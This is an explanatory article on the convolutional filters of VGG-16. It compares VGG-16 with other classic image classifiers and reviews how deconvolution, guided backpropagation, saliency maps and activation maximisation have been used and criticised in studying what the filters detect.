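# What the filters of VGG-16 detect, and how it compares with other classic convolutional networks

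## VGG-16 and the filters inside it

VGG-16 is a convolutional neural network that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as Siberian husky, hatchet or mousetrap. Its name refers to the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford, where it was developed, and to its 16 layers with learned weights. The group's paper, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), compared networks of 11 to 19 layers to find out how much depth helps. The group entered its networks in the 2014 round of the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. It came second in classification, behind Google's GoogLeNet, and first in localisation, where the program must also draw a box around the object. The group then publicly released two trained models, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

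The public release made VGG-16 one of the convolutional networks whose internals researchers have examined most closely. Between the pixels and the class name are 4,224 filters, each a small pattern detector learned in training. Whether any of them stands for a class, such as husky or mousetrap, depends partly on what "stands for" means, and partly on what a filter computes and where it is in the network.

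### From pixels to class scores

A filter in the first layer of VGG-16 has 27 weights, arranged in a 3×3 grid with three at each position, one each for red, green and blue. It also has a constant called the bias. To apply the filter, the network places the grid over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, and adds up the products and the bias. It then shifts the grid by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a convolutional layer as one in which every unit applies the same local, linear filter to its own part of the input.

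Take a grey image and a filter whose left column holds −1, whose middle column holds 0 and whose right column holds 1. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. On an evenly grey patch it is 0, and on a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right it is −3. The filter detects vertical edges, of one polarity. After the sum comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others alone, so the third patch also ends up at 0. The value after the ReLU is the filter's activation at that position:

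a(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c))

Here b is the bias, w the weights and x the input, and the sum runs over the nine grid positions (u, v) and every input channel c. The activations at all positions (i, j) form the filter's feature map. A one-pixel border of zeros around the input keeps the map the same size as the input, so the 64 filters of the first layer turn a 224×224 colour image into 64 feature maps of 224×224.

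The second layer applies its filters to the 64 feature maps from the first layer, just as the first layer applies its filters to the three colour channels. Each second-layer filter therefore has 3×3×64 = 576 weights and detects an arrangement of first-layer patterns. A filter in the last convolutional layer has 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights, which apply to the feature maps of the previous layer.

VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps in five places by max-pooling, which divides each map into squares of 2×2 positions and keeps only the largest of the four activations. This halves the width and height of each map and leaves the number of maps unchanged, but it discards the exact position of a detected pattern within the square. After the fifth pooling, the image has become 512 maps of 7×7 positions, or 25,088 numbers.

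Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. The first two have 4,096 outputs each and end in a ReLU. The third outputs 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Simonyan and Zisserman trained these weights on 1.3 million labelled photographs, in 74 passes over the full set. At each step, the training procedure compared the network's output with the correct labels and adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It used the labels only to check the output and did not assign classes to individual filters. If VGG-16 has class-specific filters, they developed because they helped reduce the network's overall error.

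### The network block by block

The 13 convolutional layers fall into five blocks, each ending in a max-pooling layer. By convention, conv5_3 means the third convolutional layer of the fifth block, which is also the network's last.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Filters in each layer | Size of feature maps | Receptive field of each layer (pixels) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv1_1, conv1_2 | 64 | 224×224 | 3, 5 | 38,720 |
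| 2 | conv2_1, conv2_2 | 128 | 112×112 | 10, 14 | 221,440 |
| 3 | conv3_1 to conv3_3 | 256 | 56×56 | 24, 32, 40 | 1,475,328 |
| 4 | conv4_1 to conv4_3 | 512 | 28×28 | 60, 76, 92 | 5,899,776 |
| 5 | conv5_1 to conv5_3 | 512 | 14×14 | 132, 164, 196 | 7,079,424 |

VGG-16 has 2×64 + 2×128 + 3×256 + 6×512 = 4,224 filters, almost three quarters of them in the last two blocks.

The convolutional filters account for 14.7 million of VGG-16's 138 million parameters (weights and biases). The first fully connected layer alone has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, about 102.8 million. The second adds 16.8 million and the third 4.1 million, so roughly 124 million parameters, or 89%, come after the last convolutional filter. Most of the learned weights are therefore outside the filters that people visualise, and the fully connected layers could recognise a class by combining the outputs of filters that are not specific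 to it. The parameter count somewhat overstates the share of these layers in the network's work, because a convolutional weight is used at every position of the map and a fully connected weight only once per image. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 15.5 billion multiplications that VGG-16 performs on an image take place in the fully connected layers.

The receptive field of a filter is the region of the input image that can affect one position in its feature map. Each 3×3 layer widens the field by two steps, where a step is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. The step starts at 1 pixel and doubles with each pooling. So conv1_1 covers 3 pixels and conv1_2 covers 5. The first pooling adds one step to make 6, and conv2_1 adds two steps of 2 pixels to make 10. In the fifth block the step is 16 pixels, so each convolutional layer adds 32 pixels, and the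 field reaches 196 pixels at conv5_3 and 212 after the last pooling. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) list the same values for all 18 convolutional and pooling layers in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*.

An activation at conv5_3 can depend on a 196×196 square of the input, which covers 77% of a 224×224 image. That is large enough to include an entire animal and the grass it stands on, whereas a filter in the first block can respond to nothing larger than an edge or a spot of colour. Any filters for whole objects in VGG-16 must therefore be in the upper blocks.

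To explain why VGG-16 builds large receptive fields out of small filters, Simonyan and Zisserman compare three stacked 3×3 layers with a single 7×7 layer. Both cover a 7×7 patch of their input. If every layer has C input and C output channels, the stack needs 3 × 9C² = 27C² weights and the single layer needs 49C², which is 81% more. At C = 512, the width of the fifth block, the stack has 7.1 million weights and the single layer has 12.8 million. The stack also applies the ReLU three times instead of once, so it can represent more complicated functions of the same patch.

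They also tested the idea by replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in a 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer, which raised the error by 7%. Using even smaller filters in some layers did not help either. A 16-layer network with three 1×1 layers misclassified 28.1% of the validation images, while the version with 3×3 filters throughout, now known as VGG-16, misclassified 27.0% with the same training and test image sizes.

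### AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet

Many general claims about the filters in convolutional networks were first made about a network related to VGG-16. How well they apply to VGG-16 depends on a few structural differences.

Krizhevsky and his co-authors won the 2012 contest with AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels, applied at every fourth pixel. These are large enough that their weights, printed as small colour pictures, show recognisable stripes and blobs. The 3×3 filters of VGG-16's conv1_1 are too small to show much. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 151 pixels and 256 filters, half as many as conv5_3. AlexNet has no skip connections and, like VGG-16, passes its last feature maps to large fully connected layers.

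GoogLeNet (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, *Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014) starts with 7×7 filters. Most of the rest consists of Inception modules, which apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side and stack the resulting feature maps. The final module has 1,024 output channels, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) breaks down into four branches of 384, 384, 128 and 128, so there is no single last convolutional layer to compare with conv5_3. Instead of using large fully connected layers, GoogLeNet takes the mean of each final feature map (global average pooling) and computes the class scores from the 1,024 means with one linear layer. Szegedy and colleagues credit this change with a gain of about 0.6% in top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct.

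The residual network, or ResNet, was designed to fix a problem that plain networks have as they get deeper. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network in the style of VGG made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%, and that its error was also higher on the training images. They added skip connections, which add the input of a small group of layers to its output: y = F(x) + x. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. The addition works channel by channel, which makes filters harder to study because each feature map then combines the latest filter's output with whatever the same channel held before. ResNets begin with 7×7 filters and end in global average pooling. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and 2,048 in ResNet-50 and deeper versions.

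*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet, whose skip connections stack feature maps instead of adding them. Within a block, every layer receives the maps of all earlier layers and contributes a few of its own (32 in the ImageNet versions). Each filter's map therefore reaches the end of its block unmixed with others. DenseNet again has 7×7 filters in its first layer and global average pooling before its classifier. The "width of the last convolutional layer" is ambiguous here because the layer itself has 32 filters, but the stack that goes to the classifier has 1,024 maps in DenseNet-121 and 1,920 in DenseNet-201.

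That ambiguity can mislead. *CASE* (2025), a paper on explaining individual predictions, reports that the final convolution of DenseNet-201 activates fewer than 20 channels per class on average, compared with several hundred in VGG, ResNet and ConvNeXt (a 2022 convolutional network). The paper calls this unusually sparse. But a layer with 32 filters cannot activate several hundred channels, and up to 20 out of 32 is not obviously sparse.

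Two of these differences, the number of filters and the path from filter to class score, bear directly on class-specific filters. VGG-16 has 512 filters in conv5_3, its last convolutional layer, which is too few for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to have its own. AlexNet has even fewer, while ResNet-50 has 2,048, which would be enough in principle. In networks that use global average pooling, a single weight connects each final feature map to each class, so one can read off how much a filter counts toward "husky". In VGG-16, a conv5_3 filter reaches the class scores through 49 pooled positions, each with 4,096 weights, and then through two more layers, so no single number expresses its contribution.

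### One name, several networks

"VGG-16" is the name of an architecture, and networks with that architecture can be trained on different data. The original was trained on ImageNet. Researchers have also trained VGG-16 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories, such as kitchens and beaches, where objects matter only if they help identify the place. The filters in the two networks may therefore detect different things.

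Even on ImageNet, there is more than one trained VGG-16. MMClassification, a library of ready-trained image classifiers, offers versions with and without batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales each filter's responses during training. It adds two parameters per filter, 8,448 in all, and raises top-1 accuracy from 71.62% to 73.74%. Because training starts from random weights, filter 100 of conv5_3 in one version has no particular relation to filter 100 in the other.

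The CIFAR-10 versions differ most from the original. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Five poolings reduce each image to a single position, so the first fully connected layer would receive 512 numbers instead of 25,088, and people who adapt the network usually shrink or drop the fully connected part. A filter at conv3_2 already has a receptive field as wide as the image. There are also 512 filters for only ten classes, about fifty per class, which leaves room for a degree of specialisation that was not possible in the ImageNet network. Some adaptations also use fewer convolutional filters. *Handwritten Bangla Character Recognition Using The State-of-Art Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports results for a "VGG16" with fewer feature maps in each block than the standard model. A finding about class-specific filters in a network of this kind may well be true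 but provide little evidence about the ImageNet VGG-16.

VGG-16 has long been out of date as a classifier, but researchers still use it as a test case, largely because it is simple. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) uses it as the model of a purely sequential architecture, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before, so a signal can be followed through the network without accounting for sums and shortcuts. The ReLU also helps because it keeps every activation at zero or above. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, study rules that divide a class score among the parts of the network that produced it. The shares add up to the score on VGG-16, to within rounding error, but one of the standard rules loses part of the score on ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose internal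 values can be negative.

Researchers surely also use VGG-16 out of habit, and because they can compare a new method's results with a decade of earlier ones. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which looks for human-readable concepts in combinations of filters, tests the ImageNet VGG-16 alongside two ResNets, EfficientNet and Inception-v3. But because VGG-16 is so simple, results from it may not carry over to networks with skip connections.

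### Three meanings of "class-specific filter"

The phrase "class-specific filter" has at least three meanings in the literature, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

A filter can be class-specific in the sense that it activates strongly on images of one class, or a few, and weakly on the rest. The class selectivity index, a number from 0 to 1, measures this. A filter can also be class-specific in the sense that removing it causes errors mainly in one class. To test this, the experimenter performs an ablation, setting the filter's output to zero, and counts the network's errors in each class. The claim may also rest on a visualisation, an image that shows what excites the filter and that a human viewer recognises as, for example, a husky or a mousetrap.

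What a filter's visualisation looks like, which classes the filter responds to and what happens when it is removed need not match. For example, a filter at conv5_3 might respond to wheels. Its visualisation would look like a wheel, and researchers would call it a concept detector. It would also activate strongly for sports cars, minivans and tractors, so it would not belong to any single class, although a viewer might mistake it for the filter of the ImageNet class "car wheel". Removing it might have no effect, because other filters also respond to wheels, or it might only make the network worse at recognising tractors, because the network has other ways to recognise cars. A filter may also respond to only one class and still be dispensable, if the fully connected layers give it little weight.

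Visualisation was the earliest approach. One can print the weights of a first-layer filter as a patch of colour, but from the second layer on, the weights apply to feature maps and, as Yu and colleagues point out, cannot be displayed directly as pixels.

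## Tracing activations back to the image (2014)

Readers can learn something from the printed weights of AlexNet's large first-layer filters, but little from those of VGG-16's 3×3 filters, especially in the higher layers. A conv5_3 filter consists of 512 grids of nine weights, one for each feature map of conv5_2. To interpret a grid, a reader must know what the matching conv5_2 filter detects, which in turn depends on what the conv5_1 filters detect, and so on down to the pixels.

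Researchers therefore looked at what filters respond to. They could collect the image patches that activate a filter most strongly, or trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did both on an eight-layer ImageNet network similar to AlexNet.

### Patches and projections

To find a filter's top patches, one runs the network on a large set of photographs, notes where the filter's activation is highest, and cuts out the receptive field at each of those positions. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest patches for each filter, taken from the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.

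The patches are real photographs, so viewers don't have to rely on an algorithm to draw them accurately. But at conv5_3 of VGG-16 a patch is 196 pixels wide, and if it shows a dog on a lawn, the viewer cannot tell whether the dog or the lawn activated the filter. Nine patches are also a tiny sample. A conv5_3 filter has 14×14 = 196 activations per image, or 9.8 million over the validation set, so the top nine are about one in a million. A filter whose top patches all show huskies may respond almost as strongly to wolves.

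Projecting an activation back to pixels helps show which part of an image patch produced it, for example the dog or the lawn behind the dog. For one filter in the last convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, the nine patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects. This filter detects a background that many classes share.

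The projections also changed with depth. In the second layer they showed corners and combinations of edge and colour; in the third, textures such as mesh and lettering; in the fourth, dog faces and birds' legs; and in the fifth, whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses. Zeiler and Fergus called the fourth layer "more class-specific", but they were describing how the visualisations look. A filter that detects dog faces could help identify every dog breed in ImageNet, and each breed is a separate class.

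Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and the second layer showed artefacts from applying the first-layer filters only at every fourth pixel. They switched to 7×7 filters applied at every second pixel. The share of validation images whose correct class was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

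To check that a projection shows what activates a filter, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the filter's total activation. The activation dropped when the square covered the region shown in the projection. They published only three examples, but two of them also suggest that the strongest response in a layer doesn't reliably show what the classification depends on. In a photograph of a car, the most active filter in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In a photograph with people and a dog, the most active filter responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

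### The backward pass

Zeiler and Fergus called their method a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It uses only the trained network's weights, applied in reverse. First, the trained network processes an image as usual. The experimenter then picks one activation, sets all others in that layer to zero, and repeats three operations until the signal reaches the pixels.

The first step undoes the pooling. Suppose a 2×2 square contains the activations 1, 0, 4 and 2. Max-pooling passes on only the 4, and the program records its position. On the way back, the signal goes to that position and the other three receive zero. Zeiler and Fergus call these recorded positions switches. Without them, there would be no record of where in the square the pattern was.

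The backward signal then passes through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the reconstructions should have no negative values because the feature maps have none.

The last operation undoes the convolution. For the vertical-edge filter, whose columns are −1, 0 and 1 from left to right, and a signal of 2 at one position, the deconvnet writes the filter's pattern multiplied by 2 into the layer below, giving columns of −2, 0 and 2. Where patterns from neighbouring positions or other filters overlap, it adds them. The calculation is the same as convolving the signal with the filter flipped both vertically and horizontally.

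Because the switches come from one image, the result looks like a piece of that image. Zeiler and Fergus noted this and interpreted the emphasised structures as the ones that contributed most to the activation.

### Three rules for the ReLU

In the same year, the Oxford group published a simpler method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked how much a class score would change if one altered a pixel slightly. The answer is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, and a single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels. For the pixel at row i and column j, with colour channel c, the saliency map shows the largest absolute value over the three channels:

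M(i, j) = max over c of | ∂S / ∂x(i, j, c) |

S is the class score and x is the image. The map approximates the network as linear near this image. The paper used a slightly narrower relative of AlexNet, since VGG-16 did not yet exist. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest, with an error of 46.4%. The winning system had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained with boxes drawn around objects, while theirs was trained only with class labels.

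They also showed that the deconvnet does nearly the same calculation as the gradient. The derivative of a convolution also uses the flipped filters, and the derivative of max-pooling also uses the switches. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. The plain gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the forward input to the ReLU was negative, because a small change in that input would not have changed the output. The deconvnet ignores the forward input and blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative.

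Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. Four numbers, one for each combination of signs, are enough to compare the methods:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input to the ReLU | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Backward signal from the layer above | 2 | 5 | −3 | −1 |
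| Plain gradient passes on | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution passes on a 5 from position 2, even though the filter was inactive there. At position 3 the filter was active and lowered the score, and only the plain gradient keeps this negative evidence. Guided backpropagation passes on only the 2 from position 1, where the filter was active and raised the score. In a deep network, few paths back to the pixels meet both of these conditions at every layer. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if every filter on some path from it to the output is active and has a positive derivative.

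Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation for a network without pooling layers. Such a network has no switches, and deconvolution failed to produce recognisable structure from its higher layers. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures there, and cleaner ones than deconvolution on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They did not test VGG-16, but their explanation for the failure of deconvolution is relevant to class-specific filters. They argued that filters in high layers respond to so many variants of a pattern that no single image excites them most, so a reconstruction needs to start from a particular photograph.

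### VGG-16 beside AlexNet

In December 2014, Yu and colleagues applied deconvolution to VGG-16. They used the released ImageNet model, which misclassified 29.5% of the validation images when tested on one central view of each. The 27.0% given earlier came from a different test. For comparison, they retrained AlexNet without local response normalisation, a step that rescales activations by those of neighbouring filters. This version misclassified 42.6%.

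Yu and colleagues studied each layer as a whole, whereas most earlier work had visualised filters one at a time. At each position, the 512 filters of conv5_3 produce 512 activations, which together describe the patch in the receptive field. Yu and colleagues collected many patches and arranged them on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which places items with similar descriptions close together. They did the same for conv4_1 and enlarged three regions of each map.

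At conv4_1, neighbouring patches shared a texture or a simple shape. One region contained slanted lines and arcs, another mostly animal fur, and the third mostly water. At conv5_3, neighbouring patches showed the same kind of object, with cars in one region, insects in another and dog faces in a third.

Part of this contrast may come from the size of the patches. A conv4_1 patch is 60 pixels wide and a conv5_3 patch is 196, so most conv4_1 patches were too small to show a whole car, however well the layer grouped them. Yu and colleagues also selected the regions, and did not measure how often neighbours across the whole map belonged to the same class.

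They then looked up which conv5_3 filters responded most strongly to the patches in each region. The car patches activated filters for windows, bonnets and wheels, including several for windows alone. The dog patches activated filters for dogs of different appearances or in different poses. No single filter represented either category. The network represented a car by a combination of part filters, most of which could presumably also help to recognise a van or a taxi. The dog filters look more specialised, perhaps because the network has to distinguish the many dog breeds among the ImageNet classes. But a filter for one pose would still respond to several breeds, and would miss dogs of the same breed in other poses.

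In the other half of the study, Yu and colleagues projected all of a layer's activations back to pixels at once to show what information the layer retains. They used images of a lesser panda, a kit fox, a Siberian husky, a hatchet and a mousetrap. Reconstructions from the early layers resembled the full photographs. In later layers the background faded, and the reconstruction from the last fully connected layer kept only a few parts of the object.

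In the mousetrap image, the head of a mouse remained. Yu and colleagues concluded that the network recognised the trap by the mouse, since the two often appear together in photographs. This is plausible, and it would mean that a filter can matter to a class without detecting the object the class is named after. But they did not cover the mouse's head to see whether the mousetrap score fell, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with dogs and wheels. The reconstruction alone does not rule out that the head remained because it was the most sharply drawn thing in the picture.

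### Background and zeros

Yu and colleagues also compared the reconstructions from VGG-16 and AlexNet on four images. AlexNet kept more of the background in its last convolutional layer, which they believed often disturbed its predictions. They measured the share of zero activations over the ImageNet validation set as well. This share generally rose with depth in both networks, apart from dips after max-pooling, which discards zeros whenever a square contains anything larger. It was higher in VGG-16's upper layers than in AlexNet's. They concluded from both results that VGG-16 is better at removing unrelated information.

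The images are weak evidence for this. There were four in the comparison and five in the earlier series, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. They also judged by eye what counted as unrelated. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls such subjective interpretation, usually by the people who proposed the method, a major limitation of visualisation research in general.

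The evidence from zeros comes from far more images but is indirect. A filter outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent, whether that pattern is grass or a dog's ear. The two layers also differ in width, with 512 filters at conv5_3 and 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of the activations were zero at conv5_3 and 80% in AlexNet's layer. VGG-16 would be sparser, but both networks would describe each patch with about 51 active filters.

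Depth may not explain the difference in background, if that difference is real. The networks also differ in filter size, number of filters and receptive field, and comparing two networks cannot separate the effects of these factors from that of depth.

### Partial image recovery

A more fundamental objection is to the projection itself. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) ran a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat and projected the scores of various classes back to the image. The plain-gradient map was noisy and changed greatly with the class. The maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation were clean and hardly changed, showing the cat whether the class was correct or picked at random.

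Nie and colleagues explained this with a small network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. Take a patch y of the image and a large number of random filters. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, which are those whose weights w give a positive product with y. It adds up the weights of these filters, each multiplied by a positive number. Every filter it keeps points at least slightly in the direction of y, and the components in other directions cancel out on average. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation c and mean zero, the average contribution is

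E[ w · 1(w·y > 0) ] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where 1(w·y > 0) equals 1 for filters that respond and 0 for the rest. The result is a scaled copy of the patch. Added up over all patches, the copies approximately restore the photograph. The choice of class affects only the positive multipliers, which average out.

The same reasoning explains the other two methods. The plain gradient uses positive and negative multipliers, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution does not check whether a filter responded, and in the small network it also produces noise. If the network has max-pooling, however, the image reappears, because the switches mostly select positions where the filter did respond and so replace the missing check.

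Small filters make it easy to recover an image patch from its activations. Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters of 3×3×3 weights are enough to do this with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every filter covers the whole image, 70,000 filters did not recover the image as well as 64 did in a convolutional layer.

In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation restored every detail of the cat photograph, while in the trained VGG-16 it restored only some patches. Nie and colleagues call the trained network's result partial image recovery. They attribute it to the trained filters, which respond to a limited range of patterns, such as edges, and so filter out patches that contain none of them. Their explanation for why the remaining patches are the same for every class is less well supported. It assumes that all outputs of the first fully connected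 layer send back nearly the same signal, and their evidence is that the weights of two randomly chosen outputs have similar distributions.

The experiments do not depend on that assumption. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods, whether VGG-16's weights were random or trained. They also altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked the same to a person but VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain-gradient map changed considerably, while the other two barely changed.

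In another test, they loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. With trained weights up to conv5_1, the guided map looked nearly the same as in the fully trained network. The fully connected layers, which compute the class scores, had almost no influence on it.

Yu and colleagues projected whole layers, not individual class scores, and claimed to show what information a layer retains. Partial image recovery is compatible with that claim, and Nie and colleagues likewise found that each additional trained convolutional layer filtered out more of the image. But partial recovery undermines the inference that a part kept in the reconstruction decided the class, including the interpretation of the mouse's head.

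### Replies and later use

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed the problem on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so it also occurs in networks with skip connections. Replacing the last layer's weights with random ones changes the predictions completely but leaves the guided backpropagation map the same. They found the same fault in several other methods that modify the backward rules, including common forms of relevance propagation and RectGrad, which *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) had proposed as a repair. They also found that a bug in a well-known 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues had made guided backpropagation's maps falsely appear unaffected by random weights even in the early layers.

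The most direct reply to Nie and colleagues is *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), which accepts their observations but interprets them differently. Zheng and colleagues argue that these maps display the input information the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is, and so naturally resemble the input. They derive image recovery by assuming only that random weights favour no direction, which is a weaker assumption than Gaussian weights. Consistent with this, in their tests on VGG-16, weights drawn evenly from a ring recovered the image about as well as Gaussian ones, and weights drawn from a box, which favours its corners, did clearly worse.

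They also showed that the upper layers matter. When they deleted most of the weights in those layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. Their results also partly support Yu and colleagues. In the trained VGG-16, colour disappeared in the lower layers, and background such as leaves and branches disappeared in the higher ones because it did not activate the filters there. This evidence again comes from inspecting example images, but the procedure was different. It compared the usual backward pass with one that starts from a layer's actual activations.

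Zheng and colleagues also projected back only the strongest tenth of a layer's nonzero activations, then only the weakest tenth. The resulting maps differed noticeably for low layers, but the difference vanished for high layers. A clean picture of a dog projected from a conv5_3 filter may therefore reflect the photograph as much as the filter. A single filter's projection could still be distinctive, as the grass example suggests, because a tenth of a layer's activations covers many filters. Top patches avoid this problem because they involve no backward pass.

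Recent surveys treat the matter as largely settled for class predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that deconvolution and guided backpropagation have high resolution but cannot distinguish between several classes in the same image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses guided backpropagation as its example of a modified rule that fails such checks, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that looking at a map is not enough to judge whether it is faithful to the network.

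People still use the method. For example, *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings from patients with a heart-rhythm disorder. Sixt and colleagues concede that insensitivity to the later layers may do little harm in some medical tasks, where small local features are enough for a diagnosis and the image contains no evidence for a competing class. It is a bigger problem for ImageNet's dog and cat breeds, because a map that looks the same for "husky" and "tabby" cannot show which filters separate them.

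## Images generated to excite a filter or a class (from 2015)

Activation maximisation starts from a blank or random image and changes its pixels step by step to raise a chosen filter's activation or a class score. Unlike a projection, it does not need a photograph, so any pattern that appears must come from the network's weights or from the rules meant to keep the image natural.

### Gradient ascent on an image

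Training keeps the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. At each step, a backward pass gives the derivative of the activation f with respect to every pixel of the image x, and the program moves the pixels a little in that direction:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step. For example, if a vertical-edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 is applied to a single 3×3 patch, the derivative for each pixel is the weight at that position while the filter is active. Each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one, so the patch comes to look like the filter. The process never ends, because doubling the contrast doubles the activation.

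Simonyan and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on large pixel values. To draw a class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the edge filter takes the place of the class score, the best patch is the filter's own weights divided by 2λ, so the penalty fixes the contrast and leaves the pattern alone. A deep network has no such simple solution. Gradient ascent finds an image that no small change would improve, and a different starting image can lead to a different result.

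Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than its softmax probability, because a program can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. If two classes each have a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises the probability of the first class to 99.3% without changing its score. When they maximised the probability instead, the class was less visible in the images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses the score for this reason.

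Simonyan and colleagues made their class images with the same AlexNet-like network they used for their saliency maps. That network misclassified 39.7% of the validation images. Its class images do not show what VGG-16 later learned.

### Recovering a photograph from one layer

Limiting contrast is not enough to make a generated image look like a photograph, so Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) added further restrictions and tested the method on VGG-16. Their paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, extends their 2015 paper. They penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses fine noise. They also shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step, up to three for the fifth block of VGG-16, so that the pattern could not depend on exact alignment with the network's grid. They kept a limit on pixel values, which is especially important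 for VGG-16 because it has no normalisation layers to offset an increase in contrast.

Their program minimises

R(x) + C · ℓ(x)

where R contains the penalties, ℓ measures how far the image is from the goal, and C sets the balance between the two. By changing ℓ, they could use the same program for activation maximisation and for two other purposes. One is inversion, which tries to recover a photograph from a single layer's output. If Φ(x₀) is the layer's output for the original photograph, the quantity to minimise is

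ℓ(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

Inversion starts from random noise and uses only the layer's output. Deconvolution also uses the pooling switches, which carry information about the photograph that the layer may have lost. Inversion is therefore a cleaner test of what a layer retains.

The other use is caricature, which starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever the chosen layer already detects in it. One example used a photograph of a red fox and VGG-M, a 2014 network similar to AlexNet but with more filters. The first layer only made the colours stronger. The second layer brought out long lines, the fourth brought out round shapes, and the fifth brought out the fox's head. The fully connected layers added fox heads in the background.

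Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-16. In all three, the first few layers preserved the fox photograph almost exactly, and every convolutional layer kept details of this particular fox, although the image became less sharp with depth. From the fully connected layers, the program recovered parts similar to the fox's, but in a new arrangement. Even the 1,000 class scores, whose purpose is to name a class, held some details of the individual photograph.

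Repeating the inversion from different noise showed which changes to an image barely affect a layer's output. Four reconstructions of a spoonbill from VGG-16's conv5_2 differed slightly in the position of the legs. Reconstructions from the second fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. That layer's output was nearly the same for a jumble of bird parts as for a whole bird.

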